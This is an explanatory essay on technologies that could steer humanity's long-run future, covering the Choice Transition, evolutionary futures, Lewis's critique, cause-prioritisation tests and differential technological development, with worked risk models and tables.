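# Technologies that could steer humanity's future, and which of them deserve priority

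## What it means to steer the future

Technologies for steering the future are tools that change how a society, or humanity as a whole, makes its largest decisions. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers, persuasive chatbots, negotiation software, surveillance networks, autonomous weapons, genetic changes that raise intelligence, and AI systems that act on their own. People who study the long-run future compare these technologies because money and talent are scarce, and because the same tool can help the public decide well or help a small group take over the decision.

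Steering here means deliberately influencing the long-run course of the world, with enough foresight to anticipate the effects. A collective choice is a decision that affects a whole society or all of humanity, whether voters, a treaty conference or a dictator makes it. Many collective choices involve no steering. For example, a government that subsidises cars to win the next election may determine the shape of its cities for a century without intending to.

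### Forces nobody chose

In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe how the main explanation for what happens in the world has changed over time. Ten billion years ago it was physics, as galaxies formed and supernovas produced heavy metals. Ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, with farming under way, it was the spread of ideas and practices. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight. Early human culture was also largely blind, although individual people could plan. People made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria, and the practice spread because it seemed to work.

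Modern societies plan on a far larger scale, and some of their grand projects succeed, such as the eradication of smallpox. Still, a world with nuclear weapons, social media and a changing climate hardly looks like the one that people in the 1870s hoped to leave to their great-great-grandchildren. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas sort the influences that did shape it into three loose groups. Legal systems, constitutions and corporations are things that people chose at some point and then found hard to change. Markets, arms races and the spread of catchy ideas arise from interactions among very many people, none of whom picked the result. Their example is factory farming, which many people find repugnant but which grew out of individual tastes for meat working through a market. The third group is nature, which includes brute facts about technology, such as the fact that solar panels were easier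 to invent than cost-effective fusion reactors.

People have tried to set a long-run direction for society through efforts such as the framing of the United States constitution, the abolition of slavery, communism and the United Nations. Some of these achieved a good deal. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that neither the number of supporters nor their competence explains very well which attempts succeeded, and that all of them had important consequences nobody expected. This is their interpretation of history. They did not count cases systematically, and a historian of abolition might give the campaigners more credit. Still, it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that intentions alone predict very little about where a society will be in a hundred years.

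### The Choice Transition

They attribute this to three shortfalls: people understand long-run consequences poorly, most care chiefly about the near term, and they struggle to act together even when they want the same thing. An agent or coalition with enough power could steer if it had the foresight to understand and shape new forces as they emerge, if it cared significantly about long-term consequences, and if its members could coordinate to carry out what they thought good. Humanity has some foresight, some concern for the long run and some ability to coordinate, but at the global scale it falls far short on all three.

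Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "Choice Transition" for the shift to a world in which deliberate steering governs which new forces arise. Whoever steers must control outside forces well enough to keep that position, and must also understand and control the forces that the steering itself creates. A government that fends off every foreign rival but cannot foresee what its own bureaucracy will become meets only the first condition. They picture the transition as a process with no single defining moment, like the Industrial Revolution, and their best guess is that it is very likely to happen for some agent at some point. It might not happen if the world remains too complex for anyone to foresee how it will develop. People might also decide to avoid it, but that would itself require a fair amount of steering.

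A Choice Transition does not require a single ruler. Many factions with competing preferences would have brought one about if they were good enough at spotting disruptive new dynamics and agreeing to head them off, even if they left most decisions to individuals. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate would qualify. An immortal dictator would too, because the definition does not depend on whether the outcome is good. New forces could also keep emerging, provided that people understood and accepted them before they had much influence.

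Steering the future is easily confused with three related concepts. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy. That agency could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. A singleton may have no long-run preferences, in which case it does not steer the future in the sense used here. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that locking in values essentially requires a Choice Transition, and that an effective Choice Transition will probably lead to such lock-in eventually. The long reflection, proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is a period in which humanity, safe from immediate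 dangers, works out what it values before committing to anything irreversible. This would be a natural use of the ability to steer, but those who have that ability might not use it that way.

### A future settled by competition

Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that humanity could survive and still not choose its future. Much writing about the far future leaves out this possibility, assuming that humanity will either die out, lose control to machines, or choose what comes next. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He judges this by what the dominant actors would have done before the competition began if they could have set the course. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count, because it lies within the range over which those actors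 would have bargained. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, as when a state lets firms compete for customers, does not count either.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced, and the geographer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody had decided to make the change.

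Something similar could happen again in two ways. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices are winning then may stay dominant indefinitely. Alternatively, competition may change what the competitors want, so that a generation that finally gets to choose will choose with those changed values. Assadi's example is digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Versions that took more joy in their work, or had more fear of doing it badly, would spread. In an extreme variant that he takes from Bostrom, such minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

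Recent history seems to count against Assadi's argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would make them more competitive, and old constitutions and religions persist without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi replies that modern people have unusual slack, because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for any institution to become dominant before the conditions that favoured it disappear. Either of these could end. He admits that nearly all the specific material is very speculative, and his argument depends on what happens after growth ends, which may be far in the future.

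Three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and each moved one spot along every day. They policed the scheme themselves. On a larger scale, states agreed to curb chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finally, defence might become so much stronger than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

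If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, its probability has a floor. Write G for world government, C for strong coordination and D for defensive advantage:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G and no C)

Assadi doesn't recommend any numbers. For example, someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, given that the ones before it have failed, gets a floor of 12.5 percent. Getting the floor below 1 percent requires about 80 percent confidence in each condition. The formula assumes survival, so any chance of extinction or an AI takeover scales the result down. The true probability could be much higher than the floor, because the conditions make choice possible but don't ensure it. A world government might not know what its policies will lead to, and Assadi deliberately leaves the question of knowledge open.

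Such an outcome could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this kind of catastrophe value erosion. It is an open question how bad an unchosen future would be, and the present world contains many good things even though it is largely a product of unchosen processes. But there is no reason to expect fitness and goodness to coincide.

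### Five ways to affect a collective choice

Assadi's conditions mostly concern coordination, or ways of doing without it, while Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add foresight and concern for the long run. Neither set of conditions settles who chooses. A technology can affect a decision, such as whether to permit a new class of weapon, in five ways. It can inform or mislead the people choosing, help them reach a joint decision and rely on each other to keep it, change how much each one's wishes count, alter their minds, or choose in their place. Altering minds here means changing a person's faculties, as a drug or an implant might, while an advertisement that changes an opinion works through information.

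*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers a rough inventory for testing the five headings. In it, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo lists 47 developments that might come before advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. He brainstormed, asked around and read sources such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies and the project list of DARPA, the American military research agency, and kept whatever seemed plausible and relevant to AI safety or policy. He calls the list a brainstorm and warns against treating it as a taxonomy. Parts of it are dated, and it includes software that completes code as only a possibility. Twenty of the entries fit fairly readily under these headings.

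| Effect on collective choice | Entries in Kokotajlo's list | One consequence he raises |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or misleads the choosers | Prediction tools; persuasion tools; tools for reading what an AI system is thinking; decline in a society's ability to find out and discuss what is true | Better prediction could prevent needless conflict, or encourage it if only some actors have the tool |
| Lets them agree | Credible commitment mechanisms; better coordination tools | Promises that no court enforces become believable, and so do threats |
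| Shifts power among them | Surveillance; autonomous weapons; gains in espionage; gains in counterespionage; automation of labour | Surveillance makes terrorism harder and totalitarianism easier |
| Changes their minds | Medicine that boosts mental ability; genetic engineering and embryo selection; brain-machine interfaces; brain scanning; detailed understanding of the brain; new forms of addiction | Brain-machine interfaces could widen inequality in influence |
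| Chooses in their place | Weak, expensive or slow forms of AGI | An AI system less skilled than people could still replace them in many jobs if it were cheaper |

Some of these placements are arguable. Automation of labour is listed under power because, as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue, elites who no longer need workers to create wealth have less reason to share political power with them. Brain scanning and a detailed understanding of neurons could together produce whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that thinks and acts as that brain would. An emulation might count as a changed human mind or as a new chooser, depending on who runs it and what it does. A lie detector informs whoever uses it, but it could also support a treaty between two governments, and in a police state it would mainly add to the power of the police. The headings therefore fit particular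 uses of a technology better than they fit the technology itself.

Most of the other 27 entries are events or conditions, such as a large war, an economic collapse, a change in public attention to AI or the formation of a world government. These greatly affect collective choice, but they are not tools that anyone can develop. A few of the 27, including faster computing hardware and automated science, are inputs that would speed up the development of many other technologies.

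Nanotechnology and cheap energy could transform the world, yet they fit none of the headings well. Kokotajlo expects that working nanofactories would make most manufactured goods much cheaper, speed up the accumulation of capital and yield new weapons. Fusion power or asteroid mining could make energy or raw materials much cheaper. These technologies would let people do more, but they would not settle how well people understand the consequences or whose wishes prevail. The steam engine shaped the following two centuries more than any forecast did, but the people who built steam engines were not steering the future by doing so.

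The indirect effects can still be very large. Power that arrives unevenly shifts the balance between the choosers. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and that a similar acceleration starting from today's China or United States might leave one country with nearly all of it. Bostrom thinks that a decisive lead in molecular nanotechnology could produce a singleton. Advanced 3D printing might instead let almost anyone make terror weapons in secret, which would make failures to coordinate more dangerous. General prosperity could make coordination easier, because people who have plenty gain less from taking what their neighbours own and so find more bargains acceptable. How the added power affects collective choice depends on how it is distributed and which institutions receive it. These technologies therefore belong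 in the comparison only where they change someone's position as a chooser.

### Lewis's objection

Steering humanity's future can mean that some people control others. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, raised this concern in wartime lectures published as *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He took the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as examples of humanity's growing power over nature. Some people can withhold any of these from others, and aeroplanes can bomb people and the wireless can carry propaganda to them. Lewis concluded that humanity's power over nature is power that some people hold over others, with nature as the means. He then applied the argument to future generations. A generation that could breed and condition its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker than itself, whatever machines it handed down, because it would have already decided how they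 would use those machines. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that one age would dominate all later ones, and a few hundred people would rule within that age.

The second half of Lewis's argument concerns what would guide these rulers, whom he called the Conditioners. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that also bound them, which Lewis called the Tao. The Conditioners would regard conscience as something to manufacture, so they could not appeal to it when deciding which kind to make. They would have only their impulses to guide them, and those come from heredity, digestion and the weather. When humanity finally conquered nature, it would therefore be ruled by a few people whose own choices were governed by arbitrary natural forces. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas cite Lewis as someone alarmed by something like a Choice Transition.

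One reply is that the past rules later generations even if nobody steers. The descendants of the first farmers inherited a way of life that almost none of their ancestors would have chosen, and they had no more say in it than Lewis's conditioned subjects would have. This reply has some force, but undirected processes leave people room to resist, which a competent planner might remove. Lewis credited the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers and children with defeating the educational schemes of Plato and Locke.

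Much steering would not involve making people fit a pattern. Those who steer could value their successors' freedom and leave them room to decide, which is the hope behind the long reflection. A broad coalition could also keep its own members in check. Neither safeguard is guaranteed, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that anyone who had such control would give it up. Lewis's claim about motives is also open to challenge. He assumed that a person who rejects objective value can only follow whichever impulse is strongest at the time, but Assadi leaves open that people who think values are subjective might still converge on shared ones by reflecting carefully on what they want.

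Lewis also conceded more than his conclusion suggests. He accepted that humanity could have power over itself, much as an individual has self-control, as long as those in charge answered to standards they had not invented. His objection therefore does not apply equally to all five headings. It applies most strongly to technologies that remake minds and to persuasion strong enough to do the same. Better forecasts and more reliable treaties do not change people's values, though a tyrant could also use both.

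### Whether anyone could control competition for good

The opposite worry is that lasting control is out of reach. Commenting on Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's essay, Elias Schmied described nearly all the earlier forces in history as increasingly sophisticated Darwinian competition. His premise, set out in *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, is that entities which are better at reproducing, spreading and seeking power become more common and eventually dominate. This is hard to deny because it is close to a tautology. A permanent Choice Transition would then require controlling competition along every dimension. Schmied adds that competition can also arise within the steering process. Learning may itself require trying variants and keeping what works, so any civilisation that still wants to improve at something leaves an opening for blind power-seeking. He considers such control hard, though not necessarily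 impossible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI, argued in a talk on the competition between value systems that even if people solved the technical problem of making AI systems share their aims, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Someone who spends resources on beauty or preventing suffering has less left for expansion than a locust-like competitor.

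Humanity can steer without ending selection, however. Animal breeders rely on variation and differential reproduction, as nature does, but they decide which traits win. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on natural selection and AI, draws this contrast between blind and guided selection. Bostrom similarly proposed that a singleton could avoid bad evolutionary paths by deliberately changing what counts as fitness in its population. States already do a little of this when they outlaw fraud and leave firms to compete on price. But breeders and states face competition themselves, and one that selects traits for beauty may lose to one that selects for yield.

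Early human norms are a partial precedent for controlling competition without a world government. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* that norms at first served mainly to suppress the often violent internal competition that had limited the size of primate groups. People were expected to share and help, and not to hit, threaten or form factions. But some still conspired in secret, and norms within a band did not protect foragers from farmers outside it.

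A strong defensive advantage would ease the problem, since a community that nobody can overrun does not need to control what its rivals become. Without one, much depends on how literally to take "forever". Assadi points out that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time in which the earth can support life, so anyone who insists on permanence should probably side with Schmied. But most reasons for wanting better tools of collective choice do not require permanence. Avoiding one arms race, or delaying an irreversible decision by a century, would be worth a great deal even if competition resumed afterwards.

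Seeking permanence also makes Lewis's fear more reasonable. The more forms of competition a steering power must suppress, the more closely it has to watch and restrain everyone, including its own members. In a world of many states, a state that adopts a ruinous system may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them or copy what works for them. Bostrom lists these among the protections that a bad singleton would lack.

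## How to judge which technologies deserve priority

A funder with a limited budget may have to choose between a better forecasting system and a better way to verify treaties. Both could improve collective choices, but even a powerful tool may do harm, arrive too late for the decisions it could have improved, or already attract more money than its developers can use. People who compare these technologies therefore ask how much each would change collective choices, how likely the change is to be good, when the technology will arrive, how far extra effort would move that date, and how much others are already doing.

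### Five tests

A technology's effect depends on which decisions it influences as well as how many. Software that tidied up the minutes of every parliament would have many users but change almost nothing. Governments might use a reliable method of counting hidden warheads in only two or three negotiations, but one of those could decide whether an arms race ends.

A large effect counts in a technology's favour only if there is reason to be confident that the effect will be good. Suppose a tool has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing harm. If the harm would also be 10 units, the expected effect is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the harm would be 30 units, perhaps because the tool would help a regime make itself permanent, the expected effect is −2, and developing it faster makes matters worse on average. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*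 (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for speeding up useful applications of AI but accepts that this danger is real. Some of the coordination tools it favours could help a small clique take power and keep it.

A technology has to arrive in time for the decisions it is supposed to improve. A tool ready in 2060 cannot help with a treaty that governments will sign or abandon in the 2030s. Every other judgement about a technology is also less reliable the further away it is. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer efforts that produce results soon, before the underlying technology has changed too much.

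Extra effort can bring some technologies forward much more than others. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher on emerging technology, estimates in *Differential Technology Development* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought a technology forward by a decade or more. He also calls them bad examples, because rivalry between great powers drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In the more peaceful case of solar power, the price of a module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so early buyers made later modules cheaper. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90 percent. But fact-checking systems are not mass-produced like solar modules, and there is no particular reason to expect them to improve on the same curve.

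Some gaps in what others already do are predictable. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that firms supply safety well when their own customers bear the danger and can see it. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. With refrigerators, this incentive addressed only one of two dangers. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. These were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, a harm that took decades to understand and affected everyone. By the same reasoning, a trading firm will pay for better price forecasts, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to pay for better forecasts of a risk that the whole world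 shares.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders who compare causes often condense such tests into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Each is a rate, and they multiply because the intermediate units cancel:

good per extra dollar = (good per percent of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per percent more resources) × (percent more resources per extra dollar)

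The three brackets are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. In an invented example, solving one problem would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the world spends $10 million a year on it. Solving a second would cut the risk by 20 points, and the world spends $1 billion a year on it. For both, a 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.1 percent of the problem. An extra $1 million raises spending on the smaller problem by 10 percent, which solves 1 percent of it and removes 0.02 points of risk. The same sum raises spending on the larger problem by 0.1 percent, which solves 0.01 percent of it and removes 0.002 points. The extra money therefore removes ten times as much risk when spent on the smaller problem, even though that problem is only a tenth as important.

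A technology's importance combines the size of its effect with our confidence that the effect is good, so importance can be negative if the effect is likely to be harmful. Evidence on how much effort can change when the technology arrives helps us judge tractability, and neglectedness depends on how much others are already doing. The arrival date is not a separate factor, but it affects all three.

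Multiplication also magnifies mistakes. If each of the three factors could be off threefold, the product could be off 27-fold. The factors may not be independent either, since investors sometimes neglect a technology because it doesn't work. Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, that putting numbers on subjective judgements can create false certainty, and point out that economists struggle to forecast national output even a year ahead. The formula is probably most useful for finding large differences. A technology that is a hundred times more neglected than another deserves a closer look even if nobody can estimate its importance well, but a 20 percent lead in the final score is well within the margin of error.

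### If everything possible gets invented

A funder may want to address the threat of a dangerous technology that is on its way. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes, implies that trying to stop anyone from developing it will eventually fail. According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

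The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying or editing genes. It cannot be true of every machine, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, and civilisation has finite time and materials. There must therefore be fairly simple devices that nobody will ever build. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about genetic engineering for human health in 1923. These examples illustrate the conjecture but don't test it, because lack of time can always explain why nobody has obtained a capability yet.

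A better argument for it is the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many actors can take a step that affects everyone. If 20 well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. That chance rises with the number of laboratories unless they share information or agree to act together.

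The record of bans is mixed. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. Decades of drug prohibition have left production and use widespread. But a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in them seems low. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, costly and visible facilities, when hardly anyone wants it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when many people want something that they can develop cheaply in private, and none of the bans he examined was completely effective.

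If the conjecture holds, people who try to prevent an invention can only delay it, but they may still be able to change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. If space travel had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements beyond Earth before it could fight a nuclear war. In both cases the same technologies eventually exist, but their order determines how long people face a danger without protection.

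But the conjecture covers the whole of the future, so it is compatible with a ban that lasts 300 years. For somebody deciding what to fund this decade, such a ban is practically permanent. A society that had completed a Choice Transition could presumably refuse a technology for as long as it stayed in control. Sandberg himself treats the threat of world-ending inventions as a good reason for coordinated efforts to stop the conjecture from coming true. Better tools for agreement could therefore make refusal a realistic option, as well as helping people get the order right.

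### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. The idea is much older than the name. During China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread methods of defending cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

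Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought we probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that it would be exceedingly difficult to make any ban complete. An imperfectly enforced ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear and delaying biological weapons. He discussed the idea again in *Superintelligence* (2014) and restated it in 2019 with an explicit emphasis on existential risk.

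*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a tool for people who fund and regulate research. The tool focuses on a specific risk and how the technologies that affect it interact, so its users don't have to judge whether a technology is good or bad overall. The paper distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the damage without changing its source. Sandberg, a co-author, puts seat belts and airbags in this category. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The approach is practical only if people can anticipate the technologies' effects and change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They present the approach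 as one of several for governing innovation. The peer-reviewed version is *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

Protective technology works only if people use it properly. From the 1960s, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, that installation lagged for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

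### A model of the gap

A small model shows how much the order might be worth. All the numbers are invented. A danger arrives two years before the protection against it. During the gap it carries a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, and when the protection arrives the hazard falls to zero. The chance of a catastrophe during a gap of t years is then

risk = 1 − exp(−0.1 × t)

For two years this gives 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18.1 percent. The table shows what happens when someone changes either date.

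| Change to the schedule | Length of gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 18.1% |
| Protection arrives 6 months earlier | 18 months | 13.9% |
| Danger arrives 6 months later | 18 months | 13.9% |
| Protection 6 months earlier, danger 3 months earlier | 21 months | 16.1% |
| Both arrive 6 months earlier | 24 months | 18.1% |
| Protection 6 months earlier, danger 9 months earlier | 27 months | 20.1% |

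Getting the protection six months sooner lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points, which is a lot if the catastrophe would end civilisation. But if the same work also brings the danger forward by three months, half of that six-month gain is lost. If it brings both forward equally, the risk stays the same, and if it brings the danger forward by more than the protection, the risk rises. Delaying the danger reduces the risk exactly as much as getting the protection sooner by the same amount of time, so the choice between them has to depend on which is easier.

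Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt stress that even a small speed-up could reverse the order in which a danger and its protection arrive. In this model, a reversal has no special value. If the danger arrived only three months before its protection, the initial risk would be 2.5 percent. A six-month speed-up would remove all of it, but that is a smaller reduction than the same speed-up achieves when the gap is two years. Reversing the order matters more when the hazard is concentrated at the start, for example if the first state to obtain a weapon would use its advantage at once.

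The most generous assumption is that the protection works completely. If it only halves the hazard, the total risk over the ten years after the danger arrives is 45.1 percent, and introducing the protection six months earlier lowers that only to 43.7 percent. Keeping the original date but improving the protection so that it removes 60 percent of the hazard would lower the total to 40.5 percent. Most protective tools are imperfect, and improving them can reduce risk more than introducing them earlier.

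### Ways to speed up an application

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify four main ways to speed up the development of an AI application, one of which is to collect data for it. People who want systems that help others avoid big mistakes could assemble records of known mistakes, and people who want to automate a field of research could save the working notes that researchers normally throw away. This category also includes performance tests, such as a benchmark for negotiation software, because developers can train a system against a good test.

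Developers can also improve a model after its basic training or build scaffolding, which is software around the model that breaks up a task, supplies tools and checks results. The next model may make this work obsolete, but the gains before then could come at a critical time. As AI systems take over more research, progress in a field will depend more on how much computing power company leaders and governments allocate to it, so persuading them early could matter. The remaining obstacles have little to do with AI. A ministry might refuse to use a capable tool because the interface is poor, because it does not trust the supplier, or because the tool does not keep its data private. Better design, a reputation for reliability and privacy technology would then do more than a better model to bring forward the date when the tool becomes useful.

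None of this is likely to bring an important application forward by decades. Forethought expects a gain of only weeks or months for products with obvious commercial value, and many months or even years for those that are harder to imagine or less profitable. Companies might have done the same work anyway, or might cut back their own work when a charity steps in. In the gap model, if half of a six-month gain replaces what others would have done, the risk falls to 16.1 percent instead of 13.9. Changes in the underlying technology can also make an investment obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier machine translation systems. Forethought suggests choosing applications that the market rewards poorly, and work that is slow to automate because it needs human participants or biological experiments. General datasets should also outlast software built for one model. These are sensible ways to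 limit the problem, but the size of the gain would still be a guess.

The more serious worry is that building helpful AI applications will speed up AI in general and shorten the time left to make it safe. Forethought replies that this depends on the application. Negotiation software is peripheral to core AI research. It might speed the field up by adding to the excitement about AI and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing skilled people away from core research, and the net effect is probably very small. Automated research is different because methods that work in one field may carry over to another. In that case, the benefit of having the application earlier has to be weighed against the benefit of whatever preparation the extra time would have allowed. Forethought counts any harmful acceleration against an application, but expects that some applications will still be worth building.

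The reply is convincing for peripheral tools but incomplete for the rest, because nobody knows how large the spillover is. Alignment research, which aims to keep AI systems to their makers' intentions, is a standard example of protective work, but Nielsen argues that it also makes the systems more attractive to customers and so speeds up their development. If he is right, it belongs in one of the lower rows of the table. Which row depends on how much it speeds up development, and no one has measured that.

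### Whether technology can be stopped

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the whole approach because it seems to take dangerous inventions for granted. Scholars of existential risk attribute most of the danger to emerging technologies, yet seldom ask how to stop them. Cremer and Kemp trace this to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path whatever societies want. Specialists in the social study of technology mostly reject that view. Glass and steam engines, for example, had ceremonial uses for centuries before people put them to practical ones. Early industrialists adopted coal-fired engines, though water mills were more reliable and efficient, because they could put the engines in cities, where labour was plentiful and desperate. If the world cannot avoid building dangerous technologies, it already suffers from the lock-in that scholars of existential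 risk fear.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that reordering technologies is easier than prohibiting them. Slowing some and speeding up others worldwide would seem to require finely tuned regulation of many connected fields, while a moratorium is comparatively simple. They cite the Environmental Modification Convention of the 1970s, which seems to have curtailed military research into changing the weather. Sandberg also counts the convention as a success, but he adds that the technology was limited and unreliable. The convention therefore shows that states can give up a weapon that barely works, but Cremer and Kemp need evidence that states would also give up more useful technologies.

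Sandberg replies to the charge of determinism that his pessimism about bans requires only that very many people make the decisions and that a large group always contains some outliers, not that technology is autonomous. The speeding-up half of the policy also needs no world regulator. If a protective technology is worth having, one willing funder can be enough, so having many potential funders makes it more likely to be developed, just as having many decision-makers makes a ban more likely to fail. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that speeding things up is more cooperative, since people object much less to useful tools than to attempts to block their work.

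These replies justify speeding up protection, but not neglecting bans. Sandbrink and colleagues include halting a dangerous technology among the options, so one policy can combine reordering and prohibition. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks opponents of nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed certain reactor types without a ban, by making them too expensive to develop. This suggests that commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, whether or not the outcome was good for humanity. Cremer and Kemp are right that a moratorium should face the same five tests as a new tool. On Sandberg's own criteria, it should do well against technologies that need a few large, visible facilities and badly against those that a person can copy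 onto a laptop.

### Who decides what counts as safe

People often shorten differential development to "build defence before offence", which assumes that they can tell the two apart. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call the same technology obviously defensive and obviously offensive, and he gives five disputed cases. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate another country, but it is meant to deter attacks. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but many analysts thought the one that Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI or let companies influence their thoughts. Vaccines protect people from disease, but attackers could immunise themselves before releasing one. Technologies that cool the climate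 could limit global warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Sandberg suggests that people disagree more about whether a technology is good than about what would make it safer. That holds for airbags and for locks on warheads, but not for the missile shield, where the argument was about whether it would make anyone safer. Similarly, Bostrom's 2002 list includes surveillance among the technologies that reduce many risks, while Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

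How technologies are classified also affects who has power. Nielsen observes that differential development treats more technology as the cure for technology, which shifts influence towards those who understand and build it. Cremer and Kemp argue more broadly that judgements of acceptable risk depend on values, which a small and unrepresentative group of experts may not share with the public. They want a wider range of people to help decide which risks are worth running. Setting priorities among these technologies is therefore also a collective choice, and a few funders currently make much of it.

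This is more troubling because a single funder can launch a technology, whether it is protective or a harmful one the funder mistakes for protective. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent and varied assessors, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Re-evaluation would catch some errors, but assessors with different values may never agree, and someone still has to act despite that.

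### Predicting how people will use a technology

Even people who agree about values have to foresee uses that do not exist yet. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to build a stealth bomber. Dual use, which means that the same knowledge can help and harm, is very common. In a 1955 essay quoted by Nielsen, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" because useful and harmful techniques lay so close together.

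Sandberg points out that a technology's risks are easier to predict when they follow from what defines it. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell before building a nuclear bomb that it would be more destructive than any earlier weapon. Gradual improvement also makes prediction easier, because people can extrapolate from early versions. For example, if the cost of reading DNA keeps falling exponentially, keeping one's genome private will become almost impossible. Slow adoption gives people time to see the damage and respond, as they did with cars.

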